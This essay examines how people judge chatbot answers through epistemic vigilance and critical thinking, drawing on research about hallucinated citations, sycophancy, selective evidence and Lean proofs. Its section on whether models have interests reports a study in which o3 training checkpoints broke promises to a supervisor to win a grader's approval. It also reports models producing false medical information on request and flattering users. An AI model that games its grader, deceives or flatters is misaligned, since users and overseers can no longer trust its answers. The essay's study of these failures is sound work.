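Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. A lie can damage a reputation only if somebody discovers it and holds it against the liar. Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or third parties, but he reserves the word "vigilance" for detecting deception as it happens, so part of the dispute is about what the word covers. Defenders can also say that lie-detection experiments leave out what matters most, which is how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. Sperber and colleagues had already called for research on this. Listeners don't need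 to study Joan's face, for example, to see that she has a reason to praise the print she is selling.

Michaelian seems right that reading a speaker's behaviour contributes little. But his argument covers only honesty, and he leaves open whether vigilance about competence contributes more.

Neither account gives much reason to trust a chatbot by default. Lying takes people effort and makes them uncomfortable, which discourages it, but a language model needs no more computation to produce a false sentence than a true one of the same length, and it has no such discomfort. The model also faces no penalty when a user discovers its error a month later. If chatbots are reliable, it must be because of how developers train them and what the chatbots find when they search.

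### Competence and track record

People who are competent in one subject tend to be competent in closely related ones. A solicitor who explains deposits well probably knows the rules on notice too, because they learned both in the same training and use both in their job. It is therefore reasonable to trust a person's next answer more when the last one was good.

With chatbots, users have less idea where competence begins and ends. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web links in three models' answers to expert-written questions from 32 fields. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5.3%. Dead links are only one kind of failure, and a model that gives bad links may still be good at medicine.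 But a user who had learned where one of these models was weak would have learned little about the other.

Users can keep a record of a chatbot's errors, as the children did with the two people naming objects, but the record will leave out errors they never discover and so make the chatbot look more reliable than it is. The children saw at once which names were wrong, whereas a tenant who believes the chatbot and moves out two months early may never find out that there was no need.

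The record also goes out of date, because developers keep replacing the model. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the pages that models cite support what the models write. The rate fell from 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% for Opus 4.6, and from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 to 47.7% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 51.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Companies have since replaced these models too. A newer version may well be better overall, but someone who spent months learning how far to trust the old one has to start again, and may not notice that the model has changed.

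### Reputation and interests

Ennis's criteria for a credible source included a known risk to the source's reputation. A housing adviser who gets the law wrong may lose clients, so they have a reason to look up the rule before answering. A chatbot's model faces no comparable risk. The company that runs it has a reputation to protect, and so a reason to make the model accurate on average, especially where mistakes attract publicity, but one bad answer to one tenant will hardly affect that reputation.

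The company has other interests too. People generally know that a letting agent earns a commission, but they can't tell from a chatbot's manner how its owner makes money, or whether the owner would gain if they came back more often.

An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows how a company's interest in returning users could diverge from the users' own interests. Participants read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI answer about a hypothetical personal dispute. On the rating scale, those who read the sycophantic answer scored 2.1 points higher on belief that they were in the right and 1.3 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship than those who read the other answer. They also rated the answer's quality 0.6 points higher, trusted the AI more, and put their likelihood of returning 0.8 points higher. A company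 that kept whichever version brought people back would drift towards flattery without anyone there deciding to mislead users, though the experiment doesn't show that any company does this.

When a chatbot searches the web, its answers can also be shaped by the motives of the people who wrote the pages it finds. If it answers from a page written to sell something, the user depends partly on how well the model takes the writer's motive into account. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) tested whether language models do this and found a basic sensitivity to motives, which was weaker in realistic settings.

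### What a citation adds

A citation seems to solve much of this if the cited page exists and supports the claim, because the reader can then trust a source with a known reputation instead of the chatbot. For example, if the chatbot correctly cites the government's guidance on notice periods, the tenant needs to trust only the government.

Rao and colleagues tested the first condition on ten models and research agents (systems that run many searches and write a long report). Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% of all links were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so Rao and colleagues infer that those pages probably never existed. They regard these figures as lower bounds, but the archive misses some real pages, which would make the figures too high. The systems were mostly from 2024 and 2025.

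This fault is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their own answers, dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

Even when a chatbot's link works and leads to a relevant page, the page often doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports answering research questions, retrieved each cited page, and used a language model to judge whether it supported the sentence that cited it. Among the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but they supported fewer than half of its claims.

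When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. A long list of references suggests thorough work when the author is human, but here it was a sign that a smaller share of the claims were supported.

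In these percentages, a claim counted as unsupported if the page contradicted it, the page didn't mention it, or the judge was unsure, so many unsupported claims may be true. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, perhaps including some that the page was never meant to support. The judge was a language model, which Onweller and colleagues calibrated against a manual review of only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. Even if the real rate of support were much higher, a reader could not safely assume that a cited page supports the claim.

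An unopened citation is therefore weak evidence. Wrong claims come with working links to relevant pages almost as often as right ones do, so the link alone has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Glancing at the page to see that it is about tenancies adds little. The citation is useful mainly because it makes the claim easy to check. A tenant who follows it to the official guidance and finds the line about landlords who want to sell no longer has to trust the chatbot.

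### Honest non-signals

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes that chatbots can get past epistemic vigilance without deceiving anyone. He calls some of their features "honest non-signals", meaning that the system really has them but they don't carry the information they would carry in a person.

Fluency is one such feature. Someone who talks smoothly about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, whereas a model writes equally smooth sentences whether they are true or false. Warmth is another. A person who listens patiently gives up time, which is some evidence that they care, but being warm to everyone takes a chatbot almost no extra computation. A third is apparent impartiality. We have less reason to suspect a stranger with nothing to gain, and a chatbot seems to have nothing to gain. Maynard's claim, in terms of Bayes' rule, is that these features are about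 equally common in right and wrong answers, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, but readers respond as if it were higher.

People may already know how to discount claims that take little effort to make, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. Maynard argues that advertising looks like it took little effort and comes from someone with an obvious motive, whereas a chatbot's reply looks as though it took effort, addresses the user's own question, and is presented as help. The reply may therefore never trigger the suspicion that people have learned to apply to salesmen.

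Maynard says that nobody has directly tested this hypothesis. He expects the effect to weaken when users have been warned, face a high-stakes decision, have seen the system fail repeatedly, know the subject well, or are comparing several sources. These limits make the idea testable, but they exclude much serious use and leave mostly casual questions on unfamiliar subjects. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others. The effect might fade over time. Maynard accepts that much of human vigilance is learned, and people who learned to distrust advertisements could learn to discount a chatbot's friendliness.

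The hypothesis may be too mild for warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, describes training models to be warmer. The instructions for rewriting answers in a warmer style called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, and required every factual detail to stay the same. The resulting models were still less reliable and more sycophantic. If this holds for chatbots generally, a user choosing between two otherwise similar models should count extra warmth as slight evidence against reliability, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

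### Do models have interests?

Maynard's point about disinterest assumes that language models have "no hidden agendas" and no stake in any exchange. Sycophancy makes this doubtful. He cites research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters, and the models that predict their choices, sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on those preferences pushes a model towards agreement.

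The result can look like a failure of honesty rather than a failure of knowledge. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a test in which models, including versions of GPT-4, overwhelmingly complied with illogical requests that would produce false medical information, although they had the knowledge needed to object. Those models are old, and the report doesn't establish how newer ones would do. But it shows that a test of a model's medical knowledge can miss the problem, since these models would have passed one.

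Maynard argues that sycophancy supports his hypothesis, because the model has no strategy for flattering anybody and so shows none of the signs by which people recognise a flatterer. That may be so, but people ask about a speaker's interests to find out whether something other than the truth is shaping the answer, and a sycophantic model's answers are shaped by a tendency to please the user.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence. It studies whether training with rewards can teach a model to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to observe because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

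To test whether a model follows its developers or its grader, Højmark and colleagues further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the second copy's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The second copy would break the promise more often if the model followed its developers, and the first would do so more often if it followed its grader.

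They ran this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different points in its training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that the training itself strengthened the model's tendency to do what the grader seemed to reward.

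These checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and were never released as a public chatbot. Højmark and colleagues also treat the tendency as dependent on context, so a model might follow its grader in coding tasks that resemble its training and behave differently in ordinary chat. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often a chatbot misleads a tenant. It does show that rewards can produce a model whose honesty depends on what its training has implied about the grader, and that a user might see nothing wrong as long as the grader rewards honesty.

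Maynard's premise holds if having "interests" means having feelings and something to lose, as it does for people. The narrower sense matters more for source vigilance, and training can give a model something like an interest in that sense. A chatbot's apparent disinterest would then be misleading, which is worse than the uninformative signal Maynard describes.

### Choosing between AI and people

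Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 hypothetical situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The situations ranged from wanting to know what year the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. The students chose an adult 35% of the time and AI 28%. They mostly chose AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones, so they were adjusting their choice to the topic, as source vigilance requires.

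Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less chose AI more often. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust", meaning that distrust of people leads users to rely instead on a system that seems more neutral or competent. If they are right, some users trust a chatbot more because it seems impartial than because of anything they know about its accuracy. But the study was small and exploratory, most of the participants were young women from two degree programmes, and nobody had to act on an answer. The correlation also doesn't show that distrust of people causes trust in AI. Before the experiment, the students on average trusted AI (3.2) less than adults (3.7) or peers (3.6).

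Earlier findings show that people don't always react the same way to knowing that a source is artificial. They may prefer an algorithm's judgement when they see it as more accurate or impartial than a person's. But they rate decisions made with AI support as less fair, particularly when the outcome goes against them.

An experiment with younger participants suggests that people can be vigilant toward machines. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, introduced 180 Chinese preschoolers to a voice assistant, a robot or a human who had been either accurate or inaccurate, and then had the same informant teach them new words. The children trusted the voice assistants and robots that had been right and distrusted those that had been wrong, but they generally trusted the humans even after errors. The children had a clear record of the machine's accuracy on the same kind of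 question, which chatbot users seldom get.

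## Checking the content of a message

Content vigilance, a part of epistemic vigilance, means checking whether a message fits what the listener already believes. A listener can do this without knowing anything about the speaker. For example, someone who knows basic geography can reject a stranger's claim that Wales has a land border with France.

### The coherence check

Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners check a message against the beliefs they have already called to mind to understand it, since nobody has time to test it against everything they believe. For example, a listener who hears about a 22-year-old doctor has to think about doctors, which brings to mind that doctors train for many years. The listener can then use this belief to roughly check the claim with almost no extra effort.

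If a message contradicts something the listener believes, the outcome depends on how much they trust the source and how firmly they hold the belief. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, a listener assumes from Gil's looks that he is in his early twenties. If Gil says he is 29, the listener corrects the belief, because Gil knows his own age. If the source seems unreliable, the listener rejects the message, as most people would if a drunk in the street told them there was a white elephant around the corner.

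The listener's choice is harder when Lucy, whom they trust, says that Gil must be in his early thirties. The listener has to lose some confidence either in Lucy or in their own estimate, and it isn't obvious which.

A message can also conflict with a listener's beliefs indirectly. Suppose the listener thought Gil was a doctor, and Lucy says he is 22. The two claims seem incompatible only because the listener also believes that doctors train for many years. The listener will probably doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, and keep the firmer belief about medical training. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence, which protects firm beliefs whether or not they are true.

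Checking a message against one's own beliefs can favour a wrong answer when those beliefs are out of date. The tenant who vaguely remembers a two-month notice period would see no reason to doubt a chatbot that says "two months". The correct answer, four months, would contradict the tenant's memory and put the tenant in the same position as the person listening to Lucy.

Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance*, argues that vigilance also affects what listeners take a message to mean. In one of her examples, Carol tells John at a party, "It's late", meaning their babysitter is about to leave. John is worried about a delivery that Carol knows nothing about, so he first thinks she means the delivery is late. He can understand her correctly only if he considers what she knows. Someone who forgets that a chatbot doesn't know their circumstances can similarly mistake a general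 rule for advice about their own case.

### Do people believe by default?

Sperber and colleagues hold that listeners interpret a message as if they were going to accept it, but don't accept it yet. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, argued that there is no such intermediate state. They contrasted Descartes's view that people can hold an idea in mind before judging it with Spinoza's view that understanding an idea already means believing it, and that rejecting it takes a further step.

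Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library. In Descartes's system, the librarian reads each new book and tags it as fiction or non-fiction, so an untagged book has not been assessed. In Spinoza's system, the librarian tags only fiction, so a new novel is taken for fact until the librarian has read it. The two systems give the same results unless something interrupts the librarian.

In the experiment with supposed Hopi words, 35 students read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone interrupted them three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and they had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the false statements when there had been no interruption and 35% when there had. For true statements, the figures were 55% and 58%. The interruption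 impaired only their memory of which statements were false, as Spinoza's view predicts.

When the test included statements the students had never seen, they wrongly called 8% of them false and only 3% true, which suggests that they weren't just guessing "true" whenever they had forgotten a statement.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, then tested whether such errors affect decisions. According to Marsh and Yang (2017), participants read crime reports with true statements in black and false ones in red, and knew what the colours meant. In one report, the false statements made the crime worse, for example by giving the robber a gun. Participants who did a second task while reading that report recommended longer prison sentences.

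A 2005 experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov casts doubt on the view that people automatically accept statements. Automatic acceptance disappeared when knowing that a statement was false would be informative. Sperber and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since participants have little reason to work at remembering, for example, that a "twyrin" is not a doctor.

Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, offer another explanation. They showed 82 students silent eight-second clips of people speaking, each followed by the word "truth" or "lie", and interrupted some trials with a tone. Later, half the students had to say whether each speaker had lied or told the truth, while the rest could also answer "unsure". Interruption led to more "truth" answers only among students who couldn't answer "unsure". If people automatically believed what they saw, the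 extra option should have made no difference.

Street and Kingstone conclude that distracted people are undecided and, if they have to guess, rely on what is usual in the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so distracted people guess "truth". This explanation is less convincing for the Hopi experiment, where students could answer "true" or "false", but also that they had received no information about a statement or had never seen it. In addition, the students in the newer study chose "unsure" only 10% of the time, and the analysis left those answers out.

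Plausibility seems to matter too. In the conference poster *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. Participants mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but the opposite was true for implausible statements. However, *Processing of veracity cues* partly supports Gilbert. It found that people who read descriptions of events more often misremembered false information as true.

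The strong claim, that nobody can understand a sentence without believing it, therefore looks wrong. A weaker claim still stands, which is that people forget more easily that a plausible statement was false than that it was true. Some philosophers still argue that unguarded belief plays a larger role. *Belief* accepts vigilance as one of the mechanisms behind belief but objects to theories that leave out the others. The strong claim also still appears in research on AI. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* uses it to explain why people under time pressure may accept false health information.

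But Gilbert's experiments are weak evidence about how well people check content. People check content against what they already know, and Gilbert and colleagues chose nonsense words so that the students couldn't do this. They tested memory for a label that somebody else had supplied, whereas a chatbot's answer has no label and the user has to judge it. The experiments are more relevant to how users remember errors after discovering them, because a user who learns of an error while distracted may later remember the wrong answer as true.

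### Where the check fails with a chatbot

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, which limits content vigilance because they have little knowledge to check the reply against. They may also not look closely at a reply that doesn't conflict with what they already believe. According to Kubsch, a quick appraisal determines whether slower evaluation begins.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested people on questions where their own beliefs were a poor guide. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. In a preliminary test, 90 students got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing, although their average confidence was 64%. In the main experiments, participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with a language model that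 argued for an answer chosen by the researchers.

Jones and colleagues found that when participants didn't learn whether their answers were right, a model that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for the right answer. True claims had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their position. This is roughly what we would expect from content vigilance, because a message can clash only with something the listener believes. The researchers chose questions that people find difficult, so the check probably works better on everyday subjects where most people's beliefs are right.

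Checking a message's content can also miss invented details. Suppose a chatbot supports its answer to the tenant by citing a court case that doesn't exist. The tenant knows that courts decide housing disputes and that cases have names, so the made-up case doesn't conflict with anything they know.

A statement's fit with a reader's beliefs is weak evidence that it is true if false statements fit almost as often. Suppose true statements fit 95% of the time and a careless speaker's false statements fit 30% of the time (all figures here are invented). By Bayes' rule, a good fit then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and raises the reader's confidence in a statement from 70% to 88%. A language model builds its answers from words that are probable in context, so its errors tend to be plausible. If its false statements fit 90% of the time, the ratio is under 1.1 and confidence rises only to 71%.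 A reader who is used to careless people will therefore trust a chatbot's answers far too much when they make sense.

Sycophancy makes the problem worse. If a user asks about a landlord's notice period with "It's two months, isn't it?", a model that tends to agree will say yes whether or not that is true. The user then checks the answer against the same belief that shaped it, so a match is no evidence that the answer is correct. Asking "How much notice must the landlord give?" at least makes it possible for the answer to contradict the user's belief.

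A model often has information the user lacks, so it could do some of the checking itself, for instance when it reads advice on a web page. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested six models on web navigation, online shopping and merging code, with an adviser who gave either good or bad advice. It also asked the models separately to rate where the advice would lead, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.54 for good advice and −0.47 for bad. Bad advice still misled the models, even though they could distinguish it from good advice.

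The researchers then added a step in which a model rated the recommended action without seeing the adviser's argument for it. Combining this rating with a running estimate of the adviser's intentions improved performance under bad advice by 36% on average. It also lowered performance under good advice by 17%, so extra vigilance has a drawback for machines as well as people.

### Misleading with true facts

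An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In Fang and colleagues' example, a drug company's investigator mentions only the patients who improved. A listener who checks that statement will find no error, so they have to ask why the investigator chose to make it.

Fang and colleagues built a Bayesian model of listeners who ask this question. In models of this kind, a listener who hears a statement *u* works out how probable each possible state of the world *s* is:

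P(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | *s*, the speaker's aim) × P(*s*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that a speaker with that aim would choose this statement if *s* were true. A credulous listener assumes that the speaker aims to inform, while a vigilant listener recognizes that the speaker may aim to persuade and considers what else such a speaker could have said.

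A simple example shows how much a speaker's selection of evidence can matter. Suppose a drug helps either 70% or 30% of patients, and the listener thinks the two rates equally likely. A speaker describes five patients, all of whom improved. If the speaker picked them at random, five successes are about 69 times as probable at the 70% rate, so a credulous listener who assumes random selection becomes 99% sure that the drug helps 70% of patients. But a speaker who wants to sell the drug could find five successes at either rate. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance of such a speaker should be only 54% sure.

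If the speaker in fact picked the patients at random, the vigilant listener learns much less from the same five reports than the credulous one. A single report of a patient who did not improve would let the vigilant listener take the speaker's reports at face value, because the persuasive speaker in this example never gives such a report.

Fang and colleagues found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy in their simulations. Credulous listeners did well with cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade, while vigilant listeners came closer to the truth even when speakers aimed only to persuade. The simulated listeners were ideal reasoners, however, and experiments with people have had mixed results.

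When people can see a speaker's motives, they take them into account. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) reports two experiments, with 626 and 555 participants in the United States, on decisions about money, property and medicine. Participants discounted advice from selfish speakers who would gain by manipulating them, and trusted advice more when speaker and listener would share the gains.

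People seem to have more trouble working out what selected evidence shows. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by a helpful source, a random one, or sources that could mislead but not lie. The researchers found limits in how well people reasoned about the random and misleading clues.

Two other experiments suggest that selective evidence can mislead people as much as more familiar kinds of deception. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders tried to influence a receiver with verifiable evidence from a larger pool. Their choice of which evidence to show often distorted communication more than withholding evidence did. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised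 experiment with texts written by language models, in which falsehoods influenced opinions no more than selected facts did. A reader could therefore verify every sentence of an article and still be as misled as the reader of a false one.

A user's question can make a chatbot's answer selective even if the chatbot has no persuasive aim. Someone who asks for cases in which a drug worked will get such cases, but can learn almost nothing from them about how often it works. It is better to ask what share of patients who took the drug improved, and how that compares with the share among patients who didn't.

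### Proofs that need no trusted author

Some messages are believable whoever sends them. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a person who says in French that they can say a few words in French. Logical proofs are another example. As the philosopher Paul Grice noted, someone who presents an argument expects the premises to convince the listener, even if the listener doesn't trust the speaker.

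Few people can follow a long mathematical proof, so most readers trust the mathematicians who have checked it. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes most of the need for this trust. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. A false theorem has almost no chance of passing, so a pass is overwhelming evidence that the theorem is true.

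AI systems can write proofs in Lean too, and a reader can accept a theorem that has passed Lean's check without knowing how reliable the system is. Even a system that gets most of its proofs wrong can be useful, because Lean rejects the incorrect ones.

Even when the proof checker Lean has verified a proof, the reader needs to know what the theorem says. For example, a theorem that a method of calculation is the fastest possible may cover only methods in which each step adds numbers or multiplies them by constants. Someone who reports that no computer program could be faster is claiming more than Lean has checked.

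The formal statement can also differ from the intended one in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a theorem that seems to use ordinary subtraction may not. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will accept an uninformative proof. Authors can also add their own axioms or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry". Lean warns about the gap and can list the axioms behind a proof, but a person still has to judge whether the definitions and assumptions are right. Checking these is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

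Even a correct proof of the right statement may not settle the practical question. A proof that an encryption method is secure, for instance, applies only to the author's mathematical description of the method and to the kinds of attack that description allows for. It does not show whether the software on someone's phone follows that description, or whether real attackers have other options. Most people still have to trust experts on those questions.

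## How vigilance and critical thinking overlap and differ in AI use

Epistemic vigilance can make a tenant hesitate over a chatbot's answer without deciding to examine it, while critical thinking can lead the tenant to examine an answer that seemed normal. Either may lead the tenant to check the government's website, but the two start differently and miss different errors.

| | Epistemic vigilance | Critical thinking |
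|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Being told something | A decision to examine a claim, for instance because it clashes with a belief or because a mistake would be costly |
| What it examines | The speaker's competence and honesty, and whether the message fits the beliefs the listener has in mind | Any claim, argument or evidence, including the thinker's own conclusions |
| Effort | Usually little | Time and attention |
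| How people acquire it | It develops from early childhood without lessons and adapts with experience | Teaching, practice and knowledge of the subject |
| What it produces | Acceptance, doubt or rejection, sometimes with no clear reason | A judgement, with reasons the thinker can state |
| How it fails with a chatbot | It misses errors that fit what the user believes, or responds to signs such as warmth that mean little in a machine | It never starts, it tests the logic but not the facts, or it only finds reasons to keep a belief |

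Vigilance needs something to react to, whereas critical thinking can start because the stakes are high. This difference matters most when an answer is wrong but looks right. When Lee and colleagues asked 319 workers why they thought critically about AI output, 116 mentioned avoiding bad outcomes, 74 the quality of their work and 13 improving their skills. One woman who had used ChatGPT to help write professional development records for pharmacists double-checked them because she might otherwise face suspension, not because anything in them looked odd. Some workers also skipped critical thinking for reasons unrelated to the text, with 55 describing a task as trivial and 44 saying they lacked time.

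Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *The pros and cons of identifying critical thinking with System 2 processing* argues that critical thinking plausibly always requires System 2. That doesn't mean all deliberate thinking is critical. For example, a user might spend an hour rewording a chatbot's report without asking whether its figures are right.

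The two also differ in how people acquire them. *Defining and educating critical thinking* (Pasquinelli, Farina and colleagues, 2020) quotes Tim van Gelder's comparison of critical thinking to ballet, which takes years of training, whereas running comes naturally. The paper also reviews a dispute about what the training can achieve. Diane Halpern treats critical thinking as a set of general skills, while Daniel Willingham argues that it depends heavily on subject knowledge, because people have to recognise what kind of problem they face before they can apply a strategy. If Willingham is right, a tenant who learned to question sources in history lessons may still not think to ask whether a section of an Act is in force.

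Vigilance may leave someone with a doubt they can't explain, while critical thinking produces reasons that other people can examine. A tenant who finds the rule in official guidance can show it to the landlord. But people can also produce reasons for something they already believed, and some psychologists think reasoning evolved to do something close to this.

### From a clash to an argument

According to Sperber and colleagues, people usually think consciously about their own beliefs when they choose between a message and a belief it contradicts. However, one option can be so much stronger than the other that the listener never notices a choice.

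The exception could be common with chatbots. Suppose the tenant vaguely remembers a notice period of two months, trusts the chatbot, and reads "four months". The tenant may adopt the new figure without noticing that it replaced an old one. That would be a good result here, but the same thing would happen if the tenant remembered the right figure and the chatbot gave the wrong one. On this account, a clash is most likely to lead to critical thinking when the user is confident in both the belief and the chatbot.

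Sperber and colleagues also connect vigilance with reasoning from the speaker's side. In one example, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks Steve does have one but expects Andy to disagree if she says so, so she answers that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself or will probably take her word for them, and he may then see that they support her conclusion. Barbara gets past his vigilance by giving him an argument he can assess for himself.

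Mercier and Sperber propose in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others with arguments and evaluate the arguments others gave them. In this "argumentative theory", reasoning means reaching a conclusion while attending to the reasons for it, which excludes the many inferences people make without noticing.

The classical view is that reasoning helps individuals correct their intuitions, form better-founded beliefs and make good decisions. Sperber and colleagues argue that it does this badly. People fail simple logic problems, and thinking a decision over can make it worse. When people reason, they mostly look for evidence that supports what they already think, a tendency called confirmation bias. This is puzzling if reasoning is for helping individuals find the truth, but expected if it is for persuading others. Sperber and colleagues add that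 the bias seems to affect reasoning but not intuitive judgement, and that attempts to remove it have made little difference.

Confirmation bias can be useful in a group whose members disagree but all want the right answer. Each person can look for reasons to support their own side and critically examine the reasons others give, which is less work than everyone searching for the pros and cons of every position. This benefit disappears without disagreement. People who reason alone can become overconfident, and groups that already agree can move to more extreme views.

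Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, defends a version of the classical view. He accepts that people do fairly poorly on reasoning tasks and often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition. He also accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but replies that, if so, people came to use it for reflective thinking and important decisions. Biologists call such a change of function exaptation. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they helped any fly.

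In their response to critics, Mercier and Sperber stressed that reasoning also serves to evaluate arguments, and so helps people find the truth as well as persuade. They also accept that people reason alone. Sperber and colleagues had speculated that solitary reasoning is a kind of imagined conversation, and predicted that encouraging people to imagine one would help them reason. Mercier and Sperber (2019) later suggested that theories closer to the classical view remain popular because people are good at arguing but bad at thinking about argument in the abstract, and underestimate how well exchanging arguments works.

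Evans's reply seems enough to defend teaching critical thinking, because an ability can be useful for a purpose it didn't evolve to serve. The evidence for the argumentative theory matters more for how to practise it. Someone alone with a chatbot may have no one to disagree with them. If the model tends to agree, nothing holds the user's confirmation bias in check, and the conversation resembles one among people who share a view. Asking the model for the best case against one's own opinion restores some disagreement and leaves the user to judge the arguments. This is an extrapolation, since the argumentative theory rests on evidence about people arguing with each other.

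### The tenant's case

Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot to explain its reasoning, and it replies, "Under the Tenancies (Sale of Property) Act 2023, a landlord who wants to sell must give six weeks' notice. Your landlord wants to sell. Therefore your landlord must give you six weeks' notice."

The Act is invented, but the argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. A tenant who checks only whether the conclusion follows will find no fault with the argument. Content vigilance may not help either, because the Act's name sounds real. A tenant who knows that chatbots sometimes invent references has a reason to look up the Act, and that reason comes from source vigilance.

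Source vigilance alone can also mislead. Suppose the chatbot correctly explains that a landlord who wants to sell must give four months' notice, that this landlord wants to sell, and that the tenant therefore has four months. This argument is sound, meaning that it is valid and its premises are true. If the tenant rejects it because a machine produced it, the same distrust that would have been useful against the invented Act will leave them believing they have two months, and they will start packing too early.

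A better approach is to work out which parts of the argument depend on trusting the chatbot. Only the legal rule does, so that is what the tenant needs to check. The tenant can see that the conclusion follows from the premises, and heard about the plan to sell from the landlord (though the tenant may need to be vigilant about the landlord's honesty too).

Probability theory shows how much the premises matter. If an argument is valid, then

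P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + P(premise 2 is false) + …

Suppose the tenant is 63% confident in the four-month rule after the chatbot's "yes", as in the earlier calculation, and 98% confident that the landlord intends to sell. The chance that the conclusion is false is at most 37% + 2% = 39%, so the conclusion is at least 61% likely to be true. Rechecking the logic can't raise this minimum. If reading the official guidance raises confidence in the rule to 99%, the minimum rises to 97%.

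These figures are minimums because a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it fails. By the same formula, a long explanation can be weaker than it looks. Ten premises that are each 95% likely to be true guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely to be true.

In the original case, the chatbot cited a real Act and its answer follows from the old rule, so the tenant would not find the mistake from memory or by checking the logic. The tenant would need another reason to check, such as the consequences of moving at the wrong time or a habit of looking up the date of any legal rule.

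### Asking the chatbot to check itself

Users who can't judge an answer may ask the chatbot to judge it for them. Lee and colleagues found that 58 of their 319 participants had trouble inspecting AI output, for instance because they didn't know enough about the subject. A few compared one AI tool's response with another's.

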